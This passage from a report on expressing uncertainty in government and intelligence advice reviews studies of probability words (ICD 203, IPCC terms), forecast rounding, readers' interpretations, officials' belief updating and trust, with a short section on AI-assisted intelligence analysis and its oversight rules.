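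The researchers calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts, then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and scored them again. A forecast of 75%, which is "likely" under ICD 203, became 67.5%. They measured the effect of rounding as the percentage change in score, so if a group's score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding had made it 25% worse. Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers averaged each group's scores by question and treated the data as 380 observations instead of 888,328.

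They also tried coarser scales. One had three equal bands, to imitate analysts who use low, moderate and high confidence as if they were probabilities. Another had two, to imitate phrases such as "we assess", which imply little more than that something is probably true. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, where a larger increase means a greater loss of accuracy.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | ICD 203's seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
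|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Wide bands lose so much accuracy because the Brier score squares the gap between the stated number and the forecaster's actual estimate. So if forecasts are spread evenly within a band, doubling its width quadruples the average loss. ICD 203 limits this loss by using narrow bands at both ends of its scale, where good forecasters put many of their estimates. The superforecasters' average loss was 6.1% with ICD 203's bands, compared with 40.4% with seven equal bands.

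The huge percentages for superforecasters partly reflect how small their errors already were. A 1% forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to the middle of the lowest of three equal bands raises it to about 17%, which scores 0.028, roughly 280 times as much. Under ICD 203, the median loss for superforecasters was only 1.7%.

Rounding to the official American bands reduces accuracy very little for most forecasters. But the calculation assumes that readers interpret every word as the middle of the correct band. Kennedy did not, and experiments described in the next section find that many other readers don't either. The 0.7% measures only the accuracy lost when the analyst chooses a word, and any misreading adds further error.

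The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability. Across all forecasters, this ability was correlated with general forecasting skill, working in a team, an hour's training in probability and the number of questions answered, although answering more questions also makes the ability easier to detect. Education, numeracy and thinking style did almost nothing to predict it once the researchers accounted for skill. The organisers assigned the training and the teams at random, so those two results are good evidence that agencies can teach analysts to use finer distinctions, and that even Kent's "poets" could probably have learned to give odds.

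### False precision

British assessors use words because numbers might make a judgement look too precise, since most intelligence does not rest on quantitative data. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, other than by expressing greater conviction.

Rounding the forecasts to ICD 203's bands made every group less accurate, including untrained people working alone. Greater conviction was therefore, on average, a sign that the event was more likely. This is a fairly direct answer to Lowenthal, because if the difference were only conviction, with no information behind it, rounding it away would have left accuracy unchanged or even improved it by restraining overconfident people.

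That does not justify reporting every digit. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so the study provides little evidence on whether the difference between 63% and 64% is meaningful. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the number of equal bands at which the median loss from rounding on each question was no longer statistically detectable. That number was more than seven for 42% of the questions and seven or fewer for the rest.

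The objection is strongest for extreme probabilities. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the middle of those bands, the median score across all forecasters improved by 0.5%, although the average got 3.4% worse. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, the median and the average both improved. Ordinary forecasters who said 1% or 99% were too often badly wrong. An AI advisor that tends towards overconfidence should use such numbers only after showing that its past ones were accurate.

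The study also had limits that matter for government work. The forecasters were volunteers, and on average they made their predictions 76 days before a question closed, so the results may not apply to a ten-year policy. All the questions concerned future events, but analysts often have to judge a present fact, such as what a ship is carrying. The researchers expect present facts to be easier to judge precisely but had no data on them. They also could not observe whether officials trust "70%" more than they should, which a later section covers.

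Friedman and colleagues recommend giving numbers alongside the words. This addresses much of the British concern about false precision, provided the analyst also describes the evidence. For example, an analyst could write "Likely (about 70%), based on one source whom nobody has been able to check."

### Analysis written by AI

ICD 203 applies to every analytic product of the American agencies, so it covers reports written by AI systems. But it calls for "the analyst's confidence" in the basis for a judgement, and a report without a human author has no analyst in the ordinary sense. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued as ICD 505, addresses this indirectly by keeping agency staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI and requiring that they be able to challenge and reject a system's output. A staff member therefore has to adopt the confidence level as their own, which is difficult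 without knowing which sources the system used and what it left out.

ICD 505 also requires agencies to design and deploy AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow ICD 203. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and keep outputs traceable to the underlying data as far as practicable. They should tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced what they receive. But they may withhold this notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods, and at least one of these reasons will often apply in secret work. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, but analysts who use them must still meet ICD 203.

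Outsiders can check little about the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report. Neither Defense One nor Semafor names its subject or the model that produced it, or describes a review process. It is unclear whether the report contained probabilities and, if it did, whether they were any good. Even if no human took part in the writing, the report could comply with ICD 505, because someone could still have reviewed it and taken responsibility for it.

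Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects AI to be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agencies are under pressure to move quickly, and Schlickenmaier warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, that they risk becoming obsolete if they do not change how they work. The planned tools that compare drafts with analytic standards are a sensible place to start, since software can easily find a sentence that combines "likely" with "high confidence", or a probability word from the wrong lexicon. Judging whether "likely" is the right word requires evidence about the world, which a busy analyst may be less inclined to look for when the draft already reads well.

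A mistake of that more serious kind nearly caused a confrontation in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, which analysts had prepared with the help of AI, that circulated across the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which summarises the same CNN investigation and its four anonymous sources, attributes the error to an analyst who had misidentified the cargo.

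Under ICD 203, a report like this should separate what the agencies know about the cargo from their judgement that it is meant for nuclear weapons. It should also give plausible alternative explanations and name the information that would change the assessment. Meeting these requirements would help a commander who must decide whether to board more than the choice between "likely" and "very likely" would. Software that checks only the wording would not enforce them.

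## How readers turn probability words into numbers

Rounding forecasts to the official American probability words loses little accuracy if readers take each word to mean the middle of its range. Psychologists have tested whether readers do. In a typical experiment, participants read a sentence from a real report, such as a forecast that heat waves will very likely become more frequent. They then give their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. The researchers compare these numbers with the official range for the word.

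Researchers usually report one of two scores. The simpler score is the share of participants' best estimates that fall inside the official range. The other measures how much a participant's whole range overlaps the official one. For example, if a participant takes "likely" to mean 60–90% and the American range is 55–80%, the two ranges share 20 percentage points and together span 35, so the overlap is 20/35, or 57%.

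Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, many of them students or online volunteers, so the results may not carry over to officials who read assessments every week. But experts can misread probability words too. Many of the IPCC's own authors missed its official ranges when Kause and colleagues surveyed them. The next section covers studies of negotiators and security officials.

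### The pull towards 50%

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read thirteen sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. Some participants saw only the probability words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word. The table below gives the median best estimates. Its third column combines the first two groups.

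| Word | IPCC range | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence included no numbers, participants' median estimate was the same for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

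Access to the definitions helped little. Only 6% of the ranges that participants gave for these four words fell wholly inside the official ranges when they had no guidance, compared with 14% when they could open the table. Printing numbers in the sentence worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Even then, readers still shifted their estimates towards 50%. Among those who saw a range below 10% printed beside "very unlikely", the median estimate was 17%.

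Awkward sentences may explain some of this. The researchers reversed some of the IPCC's statements to get three sentences for each word, so readers saw one sentence saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. A reader who answered 5% for the two plain sentences but misread the double negative and answered 95% would average 35%. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same word, which is evidence against awkward wording as the main cause.

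The scale also produces some of the pull. Someone who misjudges a word that officially means 0–10% has almost no room to guess too low, so even random errors raise the average. But random errors don't easily explain why half of the readers put "very unlikely" at 33% or more.

In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a much larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), participants in every sample interpreted the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of participants put "very likely" at around 70%.

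In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues again gave some participants a link to the definitions and showed others the numbers beside the words. Participants clicked on the link only about one time in eight. With the link, 27% of estimates agreed with the official ranges, compared with 40% when the numbers were in the sentence. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", including the numbers in the sentence roughly doubled agreement.

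Numbers also made readers' interpretations more similar across languages, which matters for any advice that governments translate. In *Lost in Translation?* (Harris and colleagues, 2013), Chinese readers' interpretations of probability words were further from the IPCC's ranges than British readers' were, and varied more from person to person.

### The American scale with and without numbers

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the words in ICD 203. Their participants were 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, who had signed up to hear about a larger research project. Each read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats, assigned at random.

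| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only (control group) | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the participants with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two statements out of eight. Participants used the mouse-over feature just as rarely, although the instructions mentioned it. Brackets have an advantage because readers don't need to do anything to see them.

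Participants could score 100% by copying the range printed in brackets into the answer boxes, so an average of 66% is less impressive than it looks. Even a perfect score would show only that readers had noticed the range, not that they would use it in a decision.

On average, participants in this experiment put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29%, both slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. They pulled the more extreme words towards the middle, but less than readers of the climate sentences had. Part of the shift towards 50% in the climate studies therefore reflects how the IPCC defined its ranges. For example, a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% is within the American range but outside the IPCC's.

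### Stable averages, different readers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. Even words that sound absolute left a little room for doubt, with "certain" averaging 95% and "impossible" 1%.

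Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule for modifiers. Adding "very" halves a word's distance from the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. A negation puts the word half as far from the opposite end, which makes "unlikely" about 15%. In ordinary usage, then, "likely" and "unlikely" are not the mirror images they are on official scales. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, likewise found that most positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negatives. An American analyst who follows ICD 203 can't call a 15% chance "unlikely," because the official range for that word starts at 20%.

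Average readings of probability words are stable, but individual readers differ a great deal, so a minister may not read a phrase the way the average person does. In an online quiz, more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases and compared phrases in pairs. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that answers varied most for "realistic possibility". That phrase is one of the seven terms on Britain's official yardstick, where it means roughly 40–50%.

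It is hard to predict how a particular reader will interpret a probability word. In Kucharski's data, Americans' estimates were only 1.03 times as high as Britons', and differences between age groups were similarly small. Wintle and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers agreed somewhat more with the official ranges, but education made no detectable difference. An advisor therefore gains little by tailoring its vocabulary to the reader's background.

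Readers' beliefs may matter more when the subject is contested. The larger climate surveys linked people's interpretations of probability words to their ideology and their views on climate change, though the 2009 experiment found no consistent pattern. Wintle and colleagues found no relation between political orientation and best estimates for the intelligence statements, but they did not ask about views on foreign policy, which would have been a closer test. Officials often have strong views on the policies they read about, and they can interpret a vague word to mean what they hoped it would.

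"Possible" was an exception to the stable averages. Mosteller and Youtz found that it had distinctly different meanings for different people, and the answer also depends on how researchers ask. People typically say about 50% when asked for a number. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) describes how people tend to pick a value near the top when shown a spread of outcomes and asked which one is "possible". A value that high may have only a 5–10% chance. If an advisor writes that a programme could possibly save £10 million, one official may hear an even chance and another may hear the best case. Kent wanted analysts to use the word only when they could give no odds, a further meaning that few readers would guess.

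### How the stakes change the reading

Readers also adjust the number to how serious the event is. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where people tend to read the same word as a higher probability for a grave condition than for a mild one. They may suspect that the speaker is softening bad news. This suspicion is reasonable, since Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* lists politeness about bad news among the reasons people might choose words over numbers.

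Readers can also underestimate the probability a writer means when an event is severe. Patt and Schrag found in 2003 that writers and readers interpret probability words differently, and that their interpretations vary with the severity of the event. According to Budescu and colleagues, Patt and Schrag suspected that the public would underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports as a result. Readers who expect writers to use stronger words for worse events will take those words to mean lower probabilities. An advisor that tries to correct for severity by choosing a stronger or weaker word could therefore make the misreading worse.

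Readers also interpret the same probability word differently depending on whether it describes success or failure. Dhami and Mandel describe research on intelligence analysis in which people assigned higher numbers to low-probability words when they described failure than when they described success. The reverse was true for high-probability words. A reader told that "the barrier is unlikely to fail" may therefore think failure is more likely than the writer meant, even if the same reader interprets "the barrier is unlikely to work" as intended.

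### Why "unlikely" can sound like "no"

Negative words such as "unlikely" cause more disagreement than positive ones. In the experiment on ICD 203, the standard deviation of best estimates (a measure of their spread) was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". Negative words also direct attention to the event not happening, an effect that the numbers don't capture.

*Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) compared the IPCC's terms with positive ones such as "a small probability". People gave the two sets of terms similar percentages. Then 55 participants played a game in which they read landslide forecasts and decided whether to evacuate. They gained 20 points for a correct evacuation, lost 5 for a needless one, and lost 50 for staying put when a landslide came. Under this scoring, evacuating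 gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a landslide is above about 7%.

Participants in the landslide game evacuated more often when the forecast used positive words, such as "a small probability", than when it used the IPCC's wording, such as "unlikely". With the positive words, they failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions instead of 11%, but ordered needless evacuations in 31% instead of 17%. They made more mistakes overall but still earned more points, because the game deducted far more points for a missed landslide than for a needless evacuation. If a needless evacuation had lost them 50 points and a missed landslide 5, evacuating would have made sense only when the chance of a landslide was above 67%, and the positive wording would probably have lowered their scores. "A small probability" is no more neutral than "unlikely". It pushes people towards precaution,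 which helps only when taking precautions does little damage compared with the harm they could prevent.

The wording can also change what readers think of the science. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 UK residents. In one, when a scientist in an imagined round-table discussion called a certain rise in temperature "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the scientist disagreed with the others and 22% thought the scientist agreed. When the scientist instead said there was "a small possibility" of the same rise, the figures were almost exactly reversed. Yet participants took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability (24%) than "a small possibility" (19%).

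In another experiment, 802 people each read one of four statements about the chance of global warming reaching 3°C, all attributed to the IPCC. They estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Statement | Average number thought to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
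| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

Reversing the sentence to use "likely" did not help, as the last row shows. The number worked as well as the positive words. The wording did not detectably change how concerned people were, although the researchers had expected it to.

The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) presents the result as evidence that "unlikely" makes people think scientists are divided, and warns that this can help misinformation spread, which the experiments did not measure. A narrower explanation is that many people in Britain expect a good deal of warming, so they may take "unlikely to reach 3°C" as a claim that most scientists would dispute. This fits a further experiment, in which "unlikely" lowered perceived agreement among scientists when the projected warming was below what participants already expected, but had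 no significant effect when it was above.

If this is right, "unlikely" is riskiest when an advisor uses it for something an official expects to happen. The official may then conclude that the advisor holds a minority view when it is reporting a settled one. Juanchich and colleagues did not test policymakers, and they call for research on whether the effect extends to them. They do not want to abolish negative words, since "unlikely" works well for a claim that readers can safely set aside.

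### Comparing the remedies

A published table of definitions is the most common remedy but also the weakest, because most people do not open it. Positive wording can change what readers pay attention to and how united they think the experts are, but it does little to correct the number they have in mind. In the experiments so far, printing the range in the sentence brought readers' estimates closer to the official range, and "10–33%" made scientists seem as united as the positive phrase "a small probability" did.

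Wintle and colleagues cite research in which readers' estimates drifted less towards 50% when they saw both limits of a range, as in "66–100%", than when they saw only "above 66%". When Budescu and colleagues put a 10-point range beside "likely", participants' own ranges averaged 19 points, compared with 32 when they saw the IPCC's full range. An advisor that can defend "likely (70–80%)" should therefore print that range instead of the default.

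Writers may dislike the numbers at first. A Canadian intelligence unit put figures such as "1/10" beside its probability words in a trial between 2004 and 2011. Wintle and colleagues report that its members initially worried that the figures would look scientifically calculated, but got used to the practice. Dhami and Mandel would go further and replace vague words with precise numbers. They note that people usually prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

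Another approach is to change the definitions to suit the readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used answers from more than 300 Americans to work out how well each probability fitted each word. They averaged these judgements into a curve for each word and set the boundary between neighbouring words at the probability where both fitted equally well.

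| Word | IPCC range | Range from American readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

The researchers then compared the IPCC's ranges and the new ones with how British and Australian participants interpreted IPCC sentences. About a quarter of the participants' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges, even though they had access to those ranges, while 40–50% fell inside the new ones. The researchers also built a lexicon from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British analysts' interpretations matched it, compared with 56% for the British lexicon of the time and 53% for the American one. For most phrases, the British analysts' interpretations were closer to the American definitions than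 to their own service's. These samples are small, but the participants were professionals.

The new climate ranges also have drawbacks. An advisor could call something "likely" when it had a 45% chance and would probably not happen. "Very likely" would now cover both 76% and 99%, and Friedman and colleagues found that good forecasters lose the most accuracy when bands at the ends of the scale are wide. Adding words for the extremes, as the analysts' lexicon does, would help. Changing the definitions would also make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

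Printing a numerical range in brackets after each probability word reduces the need to redefine the words. But an aide who briefs a minister aloud, or a language model that shortens the document, may drop the range and keep the word. The minister then hears "very likely" in its everyday sense, which for many readers is well below the 90% that the IPCC intends. An advisor whose advice will be passed on should therefore print the number and also choose a word that would not mislead much without it.

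## How officials use the probabilities they are given

An official can read a probability as the advisor meant it and still not act on it. The official may trust an earlier opinion more, be bound by a negotiating position, or care more about the size of a benefit than about how certain it is. Experiments on this use real officials much less often than students and online volunteers, and those that do mostly measure what officials say they would do.

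### Forecasts at the Paris climate conference

For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. The interviewees came from more than 100 countries and used climate forecasts in their work. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations, and the rest were other policymakers.

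Participants first gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100 (below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C), assuming that countries carried out their current pledges. The interviewers then showed them the projections of 30 climate models for a path on which global emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, and asked for the four probabilities again, this time assuming that path. Each participant saw one of three charts, chosen at random. All three had a box covering the middle 90% of the projections and a line at the average. One chart showed nothing more, another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

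About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% changed none of their four estimates. Overall, the new estimates stayed closer to the policymakers' original views than to the models' figures. The researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students who had spent months preparing to play negotiators in a simulation. The paper gives this group's size as 140 in one place and 113 in another. The students started from similar estimates but ended up closer to the models' figures, and 25% adopted them.

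Policymakers were more confident in their original estimates than the students were, which may explain part of the difference. Negotiators also stayed further from the models than the other policymakers in Paris did, perhaps because they hesitated to depart from their country's position. Bosetti and colleagues suggest in a preprint that some participants may have let doubts about the emissions path affect their answers, although they were supposed to take the path as given. Those participants would then have been answering a different question rather than resisting the science.

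It isn't clear that the policymakers should have moved further towards the models' figures. The preprint said that adopting those figures was the rational response for anyone without special knowledge, but the published version conceded that people aware of controversies over the forecasts could reasonably give more weight to their own views. IPCC authors had also used their own judgement when interpreting model results.

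The chart with a dot for every model brought policymakers closer to the projections than the other charts did, except for warming above 4°C. The choice of chart made no significant difference for students, so testing only on students would have missed the effect. An AI policy advisor could plot its sources' estimates in the same way, though the dots would mislead if the sources made the same errors.

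Bosetti and colleagues report that only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%. The students did not do significantly better, and earlier studies found similar errors among doctors, lawyers and options traders. One explanation is that people start from 50% for each outcome, however many outcomes there are, which pushes the total above 100%. The researchers rescaled the answers. For example, estimates of 20%, 50%, 40% and 15%, which total 125%, would become 16%, 40%, 32% and 12%. Someone whose estimates total more than 100% may understand each probability separately but still overestimate several risks at once. An advisor can make this mistake less likely by listing all the outcomes together with their total.

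### Numbers and risky decisions

People who worry about false precision also fear that numbers encourage officials to act on a guess. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials from two advanced military education programmes. Most were senior US officers, and the others were foreign officers and civilians from bodies such as the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

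The officials read invented cases that gave probabilities in either words or numbers. They rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. In one case, American hostages were "likely" (65%) to be at a compound in Syria, and special forces were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive if they were there.

One group of 199 officials read only about the hostage raid. Giving them probabilities in numbers instead of words lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces, in more and less favourable versions. Their support for the version of the raid that the first group read was 0.92 points lower with numbers, but the average effect across all the cases was 0.10 points and not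 statistically significant. Among 1,458 online participants, the average reduction was a clear 0.45 points.

These results are good evidence against the claim that numbers make officials more likely to act. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker, because it comes largely from one hostage case. That case may have stood out because "likely" and "very likely" both sound encouraging, but 65% of 80% is 52%, so the raid had only about an even chance of rescuing the hostages. The experiment did not test this explanation. More caution is not always better, since waiting can lead to deaths. Numbers did not significantly change how confident the officials felt about their decisions.

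The results were less favourable to numbers when the 208 officials estimated probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven probability words. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words, and their Brier scores were 14% worse. The gap in Brier scores shrank to 6–8% when Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser assigned different numerical values to the words. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the gap was not statistically significant.

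This result is probably compatible with the finding that rounding forecasts to words makes them less accurate. In that study everyone had already given a number, whereas here some people thought in words from the start, which probably restrained those who would otherwise have claimed too much. Numbers therefore seem safer for people reading an estimate than for poor estimators producing one. For an AI advisor, much depends on whether its own numbers are too extreme, which the next section examines.

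### What changes officials' minds

Officials want evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials would pay out of their own pockets to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they learned them. According to a brief from Columbia Business School, the 900 officials who took part offered an average of about $36 for the results of one evaluation of an early childhood programme.

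How far a result should change someone's mind depends on how precise it is. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new study finds 4 points. If the study's standard error is also 1 point, the official should weight the prior estimate and the study equally, which gives a new estimate of 3 points. If the standard error is 3 points, the study should get a weight of 1/(1 + 3²), or one-tenth, and the estimate should rise only to 2.2 points.

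In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared real people with this rule. They recruited 400 participants, mainly through development banks' workshops and offices. About one-fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. At the start, the policymakers expected larger benefits from the programmes than the researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they knew the studies less well.

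All three groups then saw invented results. When they updated their estimates, they gave more weight to good news than to bad and took too little account of how wide the confidence intervals were. The evidence for the second error is weaker, because it was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. In a simulation based on these errors, a typical participant who had seen six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of the correct 4.1, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

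Uncertainty affected participants' choices more when they divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wider confidence intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to them. Participants also responded better to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. An official may not know how to interpret "95% CI: −1 to 9" but can see that a study of 40 schools is small.

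Officials may give sample size much less weight when they also have other information to consider. In *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), 1,713 American local government employees compared invented programmes described on 15 dimensions. The table shows how much various changes raised their chance of recommending a programme.

| Change in the description | Increase in percentage points |
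|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Lower cost instead of higher | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 (not statistically significant) |

Participants also rated the evidence for a programme as more trustworthy when the programme's effect was large, even if the method was the same. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and most participants leaned Democratic, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Nakajima (2021) did find that American education officials preferred larger studies, but they too had no preference for experiments over observational research.

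An advisor who writes "cuts homelessness by 40% (low confidence)" can't count on officials to discount the 40% because of the low confidence. It would be safer to give a smaller estimate that already allows for the weakness of the evidence, and to explain the adjustment.

Officials can also respond too little to the size of an effect. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) found that US government policymakers valued a programme with 10% more impact only about 3% more highly. Showing programmes side by side, or combining several features of their impact into one figure, raised this to about 5%. Officials may see that a large effect is better than none but be unable to judge how much better. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that these aids also made people more certain of their valuations, which would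 be harmful if the combined figure were wrong.

Nearly all of these studies are survey experiments, whereas an official at work has a minister, a budget and colleagues to consider. *BRIDGE Trial*, which Arinaitwe Makaaru and colleagues (2026) registered in April, should come closer to ordinary work. They plan to send up to 18 evidence briefs to 240 senior Ugandan civil servants over 18 months.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

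Advisors often fear that readers will see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range (such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 around an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

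| What readers saw | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the report's writers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant, but when the researchers pooled four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number. The comparison puts the verbal version at a little disadvantage, because "somewhat higher or lower" conveys less than the range does. A reader who imagines that the unemployment figure could be off by half a million has good reason to trust it less.

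Later work mostly agrees. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave more than 10,000 people statistics on COVID-19. According to the Royal Society's summary, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while vague statements about uncertainty lowered both. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (2026), Dries, Schneider and colleagues combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

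Reporting disagreement between experts damages credibility more than reporting uncertainty they share. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting a lack of consensus slightly lowered it. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which a source had less credibility when half the experts asserted a link and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. An advisor should still report real disagreement, but can add what both sides accept.

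Admitting uncertainty can also protect an advisor who turns out to be wrong. In an experiment described in the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people learned that COVID-19 vaccines were less effective than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first heard an uncertain message. Dries, McDowell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When evidence changes*, an 800-person online experiment about a vaccine's side effects. This matters to government advisors because they usually have to advise the same officials again after a forecast fails.

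The participants in these trust experiments were members of the public, and the sources were human scientists, officials and institutions. A minister's staff might tolerate ranges more than the public does, because they see many of them, or less, because they need a single figure for a speech.

### The case for vagueness

Vague language protects advisors from blame. An analyst who writes that a coup is "a real possibility" can claim afterwards to have been right whether or not it happens. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser cite research that calls this "elastic redefinition". A number gives less protection, since an advisor who said 20% will face criticism if the event occurs. A record of many forecasts is the best defence, but it helps only if superiors will look at all of it.

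Vagueness also leaves room to negotiate. People who disagree about the odds can sign the same sentence, as Kent's colleagues did in 1951, and a delegation can accept a text without conceding a number that weakens its position. This can be useful when the text is meant to secure an agreement. It's harder to defend in advice, because it hides the advisors' disagreement from the minister.

Officials also ask for clear answers, sometimes with good reason. In 2018 the IPCC reported that paths limiting warming to 1.5°C reached net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050, and its next assessment put the date in the early or mid-2050s. Parris, Anger-Kraavi and Peters (2023), in *Does a change in the 'global net zero' language matter?*, surveyed 426 people at the 2021 climate conference and found that respondents strongly preferred a stable long-term target, even as new science arrived. Thousands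 of companies and governments can't easily plan around a date that keeps moving. But governments choose their targets, so they can keep a target fixed while their advisors report honestly how uncertain the underlying estimate is.

The economist Charles Manski has criticised what he calls "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. One of his main examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for a complicated bill's effect on the federal deficit over ten years. Manski argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible, and that analysts should report the range that credible assumptions support. In the insulation example, an advisor could promise a national saving of exactly 6% only by assuming that the pilot had no sampling error and that its homes were typical.

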